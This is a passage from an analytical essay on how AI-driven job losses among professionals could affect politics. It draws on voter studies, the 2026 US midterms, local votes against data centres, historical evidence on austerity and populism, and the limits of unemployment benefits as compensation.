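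The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tested messages on 1,063 people and reached a more hopeful conclusion for campaigners. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, and the risk of human extinction had the least. Both studies can be right, because the think tank compared AI messages with one another, while Battiston and colleagues compared them with no message. Jobs may be the best AI issue for a campaign but still a weaker issue than immigration or offshoring. Battiston and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring.

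People may respond more strongly when they see AI do their own job. In another experiment the researchers cite, workers watched a video of a language model performing the main task of their occupation. This changed their views on taxing automation and regulating AI, but not on ordinary redistribution. The result suggests professionals who felt directly threatened might look for a party that would restrict AI, as some on the radical left would, rather than one that offered higher benefits.

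In the United States, opinions about the threat have begun to divide along party lines. In their revised paper, Bloom and Makridis found no reliable difference through 2025 between Democrats and Republicans in how likely they thought they were to lose their own jobs to technology, but by the first quarter of 2026 there was a gap of 4.2 percentage points. Democrats also used AI at work more often (30.1% against 25%), but that difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for education. The gap in perceived risk remained, so it probably reflects something other than the jobs the two parties' supporters hold.

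The partisan gap could weaken professionals no matter which party's supporters are more worried. Two accountants at the same firm face the same software, but they are less likely to campaign together if one believes the danger is real and the other sees the warnings as the opposing party's propaganda. The gap appeared within a few months, though, and could close again.

### American politics in late 2026

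Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, found no single Democratic mandate on AI, since the party's winners came from very different states. The result also does not prove that anxiety about AI moved voters. Curi (2026) reported in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* that Democrats had spent $4 million on ads testing the issue in a few competitive House races, but the two big-spending AI groups mostly avoided mentioning AI in theirs.

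Most proposals from the left aimed to tax AI or slow it down. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of AI companies to create a public fund. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. In Michigan, the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed wanted a new federal agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, and linked the subject to jobs.

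President Trump's administration promoted faster construction, fewer regulatory obstacles and exports of American AI. Its supporters argue that early regulation protects large companies from competition, as Vice President JD Vance warned when he was a senator. In September 2026 the White House reached an agreement with AI companies that relied on the companies' own safeguards, outside audits and board oversight. The president had planned to discuss with AI companies whether the government should own part of them.

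Some members of both parties wanted similar measures. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, also called for a pause in building data centres, as Newsweek reported in *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had sponsored a bill to make data centres provide their own power, so that households would not bear the cost. In July, a bipartisan pair of senators had asked for better data on how AI affects work, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Better data would help professionals make their case, since cuts in hiring are hard to see.

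The clearest public rejection of the AI industry came in local votes on data centres, held on the same day as the midterms. Voters in ten states considered 41 measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters opposed the projects and that citizens, rather than elected officials, started more than half of the measures.

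Opponents mostly cited electricity bills, water use and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use and local control. Fear of losing work to AI also came up in some campaigns, such as those in Pennsylvania described in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026). Still, these votes do not amount to a revolt by displaced professionals. Local bans would not help them much either, because a bank in Chicago can use software that runs on computers in another state.

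The votes do suggest an alliance that professionals could join. A retired farmer worried about his well and a young programmer without a job may both want to slow the industry. The alliance might end if companies paid for their own power and water, because that would satisfy the farmer but the programmer would still be out of work.

### Could professionals lose their leverage?

Many people worry that angry professionals would damage democracy. Some worry instead that displaced professionals would be too weak to defend it. On this second view, people in power listen to a group partly because they need it. Hospital doctors can win a dispute because strikes harm patients. Governments depend on taxes from well-paid employees, and on officials and judges who could refuse to carry out an unlawful order. If AI could do most of this work, a strike would cost employers little and a government could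 replace officials who refused. Mounk's claim that elites historically shared power because they needed the middle class raises the same fear.

Money and influence might also move to the owners of AI. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* argues that AI has concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in *regulatory capture*, or shaping the rules meant to restrain them. If much more of a country's tax revenue came from a few such companies, ministers would have more reason to please them.

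Professionals who lose their jobs keep their votes, which give them power as long as elections stay fair. Politicians court retired people, who do no paid work, because so many of them vote. Votes might protect people less in the extreme case where a government no longer needs the officials who run elections or the judges who settle disputes over them. Unemployment can also make people feel powerless even when they keep all their legal rights. González-Rostani cites a study of 26 European countries in which unemployed people were less likely than others to think their political actions matter.

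The data-centre votes partly support both sides. Most of the residents did not work for AI companies and could not have threatened to strike, but they stopped projects that some of the world's richest companies wanted. They could do so because the companies needed land, electricity and local permission. Professionals may therefore keep some influence as citizens after they lose it as workers, although mostly over where companies build and much less over what the software does.

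History also gives reason to doubt how much this leverage mattered. In Jarausch's account, the Nazi government still needed teachers, judges and lawyers, yet most of them did not use that power to obstruct it. If professionals rarely use their power to refuse, losing it would harm democracy less than the argument implies. But a few refusals can matter a great deal, as when an election official declines to change a count, and software that simply followed its instructions would not refuse.

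The argument also assumes that AI replaces nearly all of a profession's work. If it replaced only part, the people who did the rest could become harder to replace. A hospital that used AI to read its scans might depend heavily on the few radiologists who checked the doubtful ones. Those radiologists would have more bargaining power than before, while colleagues who had lost their jobs would have almost none. American payroll records already show a milder version of this division. Experienced professionals have mostly kept their jobs, and with them the power to strike, refuse to cooperate and run professional bodies. The people with the strongest grievance are young graduates who were never hired and so lack that power.

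## Can government support prevent a political backlash?

There is good evidence that cutting public support contributes to a backlash, but much weaker evidence that adding support prevents one. Places with harsher austerity moved further towards anti-establishment parties in Germany before 1933 and in Britain after 2010. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether payments to workers who lost out to trade or technology changed votes. Most unemployment benefits would also replace only a small part of a professional's pay.

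### What threatened workers want

Busemeyer, Gandenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Preferred policy responses to technological change*, analysed the OECD's 2020 survey, which Knotz and colleagues also used to study graduates' fears. Employed people in 24 countries gave their opinion of seven possible responses to new technology. Their answers divided the measures into two groups. The first consisted of protective measures, namely higher unemployment benefits, a universal basic income, shorter working hours, and a tax on robots or technology companies. People who liked one of these tended to like the others. The second group, investment in education, retraining and digital infrastructure, was more popular overall.

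Fear of losing work to technology shifted people towards protection. Support for protective measures was about half a standard deviation higher among the most worried respondents than among the least worried, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 69th percentile. Support for investment was only about a tenth of a standard deviation lower. Worried workers wanted something more certain than training, which may not lead to a job, whereas a benefit payment arrives every month. A worker replaced by a robot will also not have to pay the robot tax.

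Graduates normally want less protection than other people and more investment. But Busemeyer and colleagues found that this difference shrank as graduates became more worried, and that the most worried graduates wanted protection almost as much as equally worried people without degrees. The same was true of high earners and of people who used computers all day. In *High-Skilled Outsiders?*, by contrast, insecure graduates wanted investment in skills. The kind of insecurity may explain these different results. A graduate on a temporary contract may think that more training will get her a permanent one, but one who expects software to do her job has less reason to train further in the same skills.

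The survey took place during the pandemic, when many people relied on emergency payments. Like Knotz's, it cannot show that fear caused the preferences.

Shared fears could lead a bank analyst and a machine operator to support the same policies. But other research that Busemeyer and colleagues discuss found that workers at risk from automation favoured stricter conditions for people claiming unemployment benefits, perhaps to protect their own higher status. Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that well-paid workers might react the same way. If so, threatened professionals might support help for people like themselves but oppose it for people already out of work. The study of parliamentary speeches found that few politicians were offering compensation to either group.

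### What happened when governments cut support

Heinrich Brüning, the German chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, raised taxes and cut spending by emergency decree in the middle of the Depression. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) compared places that suffered more and less from these decrees across the four national elections from September 1930 to March 1933. The working paper (Galofré-Vilà and colleagues, 2017) covered 1,024 districts and 98 cities. Where austerity was one standard deviation harsher, the Nazi vote was 2 to 5 percentage points higher.

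The researchers measured austerity differently for districts and cities. No national source recorded spending by district, so the district estimates rely mostly on taxes, measured as the average rate residents paid on their incomes or wages. Evidence about spending comes mainly from the cities. The Nazi vote rose most in cities where governments cut spending on health, welfare and housing. Death rates also rose more in cities that cut health and welfare spending, and once the researchers accounted for deaths, spending no longer clearly predicted the Nazi vote. They conclude that voters were reacting to suffering, but mortality figures existed for only 51 large cities, so this explanation is less secure than the main result.

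Places hit harder by the Depression might have had both deeper cuts and angrier voters. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border, which had similar economies and religious makeup but whose state governments taxed and spent differently. The Nazi vote was still higher on the side with more austerity.

They also calculated that with less austerity the Nazis might have needed a coalition partner with up to 11% of the vote to form a majority in March 1933, more than the 8% won by their actual partner, the German National People's Party. The researchers present this as an illustration, and the election was not fully free, because Nazi paramilitaries were terrorising opponents. Brüning's successor spent modestly on job creation, and the Nazi share fell from 37% in July 1932 to 33% that November. This is some evidence that relaxing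 austerity helped, although the economy was also beginning to recover.

The same programme cut officials' and teachers' pay, so professionals were among those it hurt, but the study cannot show how they voted.

Britain provides stronger evidence about benefits, because researchers could follow the people who lost them. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, Fetzer (2019) studied the welfare cuts that a Conservative-led government began in 2010. By 2015, real welfare spending per person had fallen by 23% in the average district, with cuts ranging from 6% to 46% and steepest in the poorest areas. The UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union, began to gain more in the areas with the largest cuts only after those cuts took effect. Fetzer estimates that austerity added between 3.5 and 11.9 percentage points to UKIP's vote share.

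He then followed individuals in a household panel. One reform reduced housing benefit for social tenants whom officials judged to have a spare bedroom. People who lost money through reforms like this became more likely to support UKIP and less likely to support the Conservatives. They also became more likely to say that public officials did not care about them and that their vote made no difference. These changes came when each reform reached the people concerned, which makes it hard to argue that they were becoming more pessimistic anyway.

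Fetzer calculates that without austerity the Leave vote in the 2016 referendum could easily have been at least 6 points lower. Leave won by 3.8 points, so a switch by 1.9% of voters would have produced a tie. Leave would therefore still have lost if the true effect were only a third as large. The weaker part of the calculation is the conversion of UKIP votes into Leave votes, which assumes that extra UKIP votes brought extra Leave votes in the usual proportion.

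Baccini and Sattler (2020) argue that spending cuts mainly disillusion voters who face social decline and barely affect those who are doing well. Most professionals, except those employed by the state, have belonged to the second group. If AI displaced them, many would depend on the welfare state for the first time, and spending cuts could start to affect their votes.

### Does compensation win voters back?

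People may react more strongly to losing a benefit than to receiving one, so the British results do not show that higher benefits would have kept voters from UKIP. Some evidence on compensation comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme that paid for retraining and gave some income support to workers who lost their jobs to imports. *Trump and trade*, an analysis of the 2016 Republican primaries and the presidential election, linked this assistance to lower support for Trump. *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection* found that counties where workers had successfully applied for assistance made fewer requests for protection against imports, even within the steel industry, which often asks for tariffs.

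If people who receive help ask for less protection, support for displaced professionals might reduce demands to restrict AI. But workers had to apply for trade assistance, often through a union, and many waited months for an answer. Counties with strong unions may therefore have received more help and also been less inclined to vote for Trump regardless of that help. The programme did not cover jobs lost to technology, so a programmer whose firm replaced her with software would not have qualified.

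Comparisons between European countries are less encouraging. *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (Gingrich, 2019) combined 20 waves of an international survey to compare countries that had responded to automation differently, for example by paying for early retirement, expanding public services or regulating the labour market. Workers exposed to automation were more likely than others to vote for either the mainstream left or right-wing populists. Government compensation did little to change this pattern. Where spending and regulation did matter, they increased voting for both groups.

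Countries may have raised benefits because they were losing many jobs, so generous benefits could appear alongside discontent even if they reduced it. Benefits may also keep people voting who would otherwise have stopped, which would raise support for several parties at once. Foster and Frieden (2019), in *Compensation, Austerity, and Populism*, point out that many western European countries cut spending on income support after 1990, just as robots and Chinese imports were spreading.

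Gingrich's result is compatible with Fetzer's. Fetzer measured what happened when particular people lost money they had been receiving, while Gingrich compared whole countries and many kinds of spending. A government can lose voters by withdrawing help even if offering help would not win them back. According to the Institute for the Future of Work, Gingrich links the left-wing votes to lost income and the populist votes to lost status, which benefits do not replace. In its summary, the institute recommends creating new winners instead of just compensating losers.

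### Can money replace a profession?

Jacobs expresses the objection as a formula. In simplified form, the payment that would make someone willing to give up a job is:

payment needed = salary + (value of work's other rewards − value of similar rewards outside work)

Suppose an architect who earns £50,000 a year loses her job. She would also miss her colleagues and the satisfaction of seeing her buildings go up, which she values at £8,000 a year more than anything she would do instead. She would need £58,000 a year, or 116% of her salary, to be as well off as before. A colleague on the same salary who works only for the money would need £50,000. If a government replaced both salaries in full, only the architect would be worse off.

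To measure this, Jacobs asked the workers in his four-country survey whether they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income. Offers started at 60% of their salary, with pension and health benefits unchanged, and rose in steps of 10 percentage points to 120%. Just over half had accepted by 80%, and about three-quarters by 100%. A fifth refused even 120%. In India, where the online sample consisted mostly of educated people in office jobs, 29% refused every offer, compared with 16% to 18% in each of the other countries. High earners were about as likely to refuse as low earners.

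People who worked for a sense of purpose were the most attached to their jobs, and 23% refused every offer, compared with 14% of those who worked mainly for pay. The low median of 60% among status-driven workers, described earlier, covers only those who accepted an offer. Offers started at 60%, so at least half of these workers took the first one and might have accepted less.

Status-driven workers were also the most confident of finding an equally good job, which fits Jacobs's suggestion that they expected to win recognition elsewhere. But the question was about leaving by choice, and professionals in a shrinking field would have less reason to be confident.

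Jacobs accepts that people may exaggerate their attachment to work when they don't have to act on their answers. Others may have refused because they expected promotion, although the youngest workers, who have the most pay rises ahead of them, asked for the least money. Respondents also had to imagine a permanent payment, but a real government could cut it after the next election.

Google DeepMind supported the survey, and Jacobs works there as well as at Oxford. As an AI developer, the company has an interest in how governments respond to job losses. The paper's main conclusion, that income payments may be necessary but not enough, does not obviously suit an AI company, but researchers without such ties should repeat the survey.

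### Work, pessimism and votes

Jacobs also tested whether people who value their work for more than pay react more strongly to AI. About 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Expecting to be replaced had no statistically significant link with intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party, regardless of why people worked. Knotz found a gap of about 3 points among graduates, but the two results do not directly conflict, because Jacobs did not analyse graduates separately and his sample includes India.

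Surprisingly, people who expected AI to replace them were less pessimistic about what it would do to their country's politics. Many of them were optimistic about AI in general. Of the status-driven workers who expected to be replaced, 54% thought AI would be good for job availability in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for pay. Workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were much more pessimistic about politics. In Britain, they were also more likely to think the political and economic system was rigged.

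This pessimism rose more steeply among people who worked for purpose, company or status. Among those who expected severe harm to their industry, people who worked for purpose were 0.98 standard deviations more pessimistic than average, compared with 0.84 for those who worked for pay. That difference is small compared with the pessimism both groups shared. People with a low opinion of AI would tend to give gloomy answers about both jobs and politics, so a general attitude may explain part of the link between the two. The survey therefore gives only modest support to the idea that compensation fails because it leaves out what people love about their work.

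### What benefits would pay a professional

Most workers in the survey would have left for somewhere between 60% and 100% of their salary. Existing benefits pay professionals nowhere near that. In 2025, California's unemployment insurance paid about half of a worker's previous wage, up to a maximum of $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks:

weekly benefit = half of previous weekly wage, or $450, whichever is smaller

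| Worker (invented) | Yearly salary | Weekly wage | Weekly benefit | Share of wage replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | $39,000 | $750 | $375 | 50% |
| Teacher | $78,000 | $1,500 | $450 | 30% |
| Software engineer | $182,000 | $3,500 | $450 | 13% |

The engineer would need $2,100 a week to match even the lowest offer in Jacobs's survey, nearly five times the maximum benefit. If she were still out of work after six months, the payments would stop. She would have received $11,700 in total, about 6% of a year's salary, while her mortgage payments stayed the same.

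The maximum exists because the programme is meant to keep people out of hardship, and the engineer probably has savings that the receptionist lacks. California also collects contributions on only the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly pay, so an employer paying the same rate for both contributes no more for a highly paid engineer than for a receptionist. Raising the maximum enough to protect professionals would require much higher contributions, and might mean asking lower-paid workers to support people who had earned several times as much. In the American experiment described earlier, people were less willing to support the university-educated, so a government that raised the maximum might lose votes elsewhere.

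In Sweden, many unions, including those for graduates, give members extra insurance that covers pay above the state maximum. Such insurance works well when only a few members are out of work at a time, but it would come under strain if AI displaced a large share of a profession at once, because claims would rise while fewer members paid premiums.

Raising the maximum benefit would also not help the people who seem most affected so far. American records show that employers are hiring fewer young graduates rather than laying them off. Unemployment insurance replaces earlier wages, so a law graduate in California who has never had a job would receive nothing.
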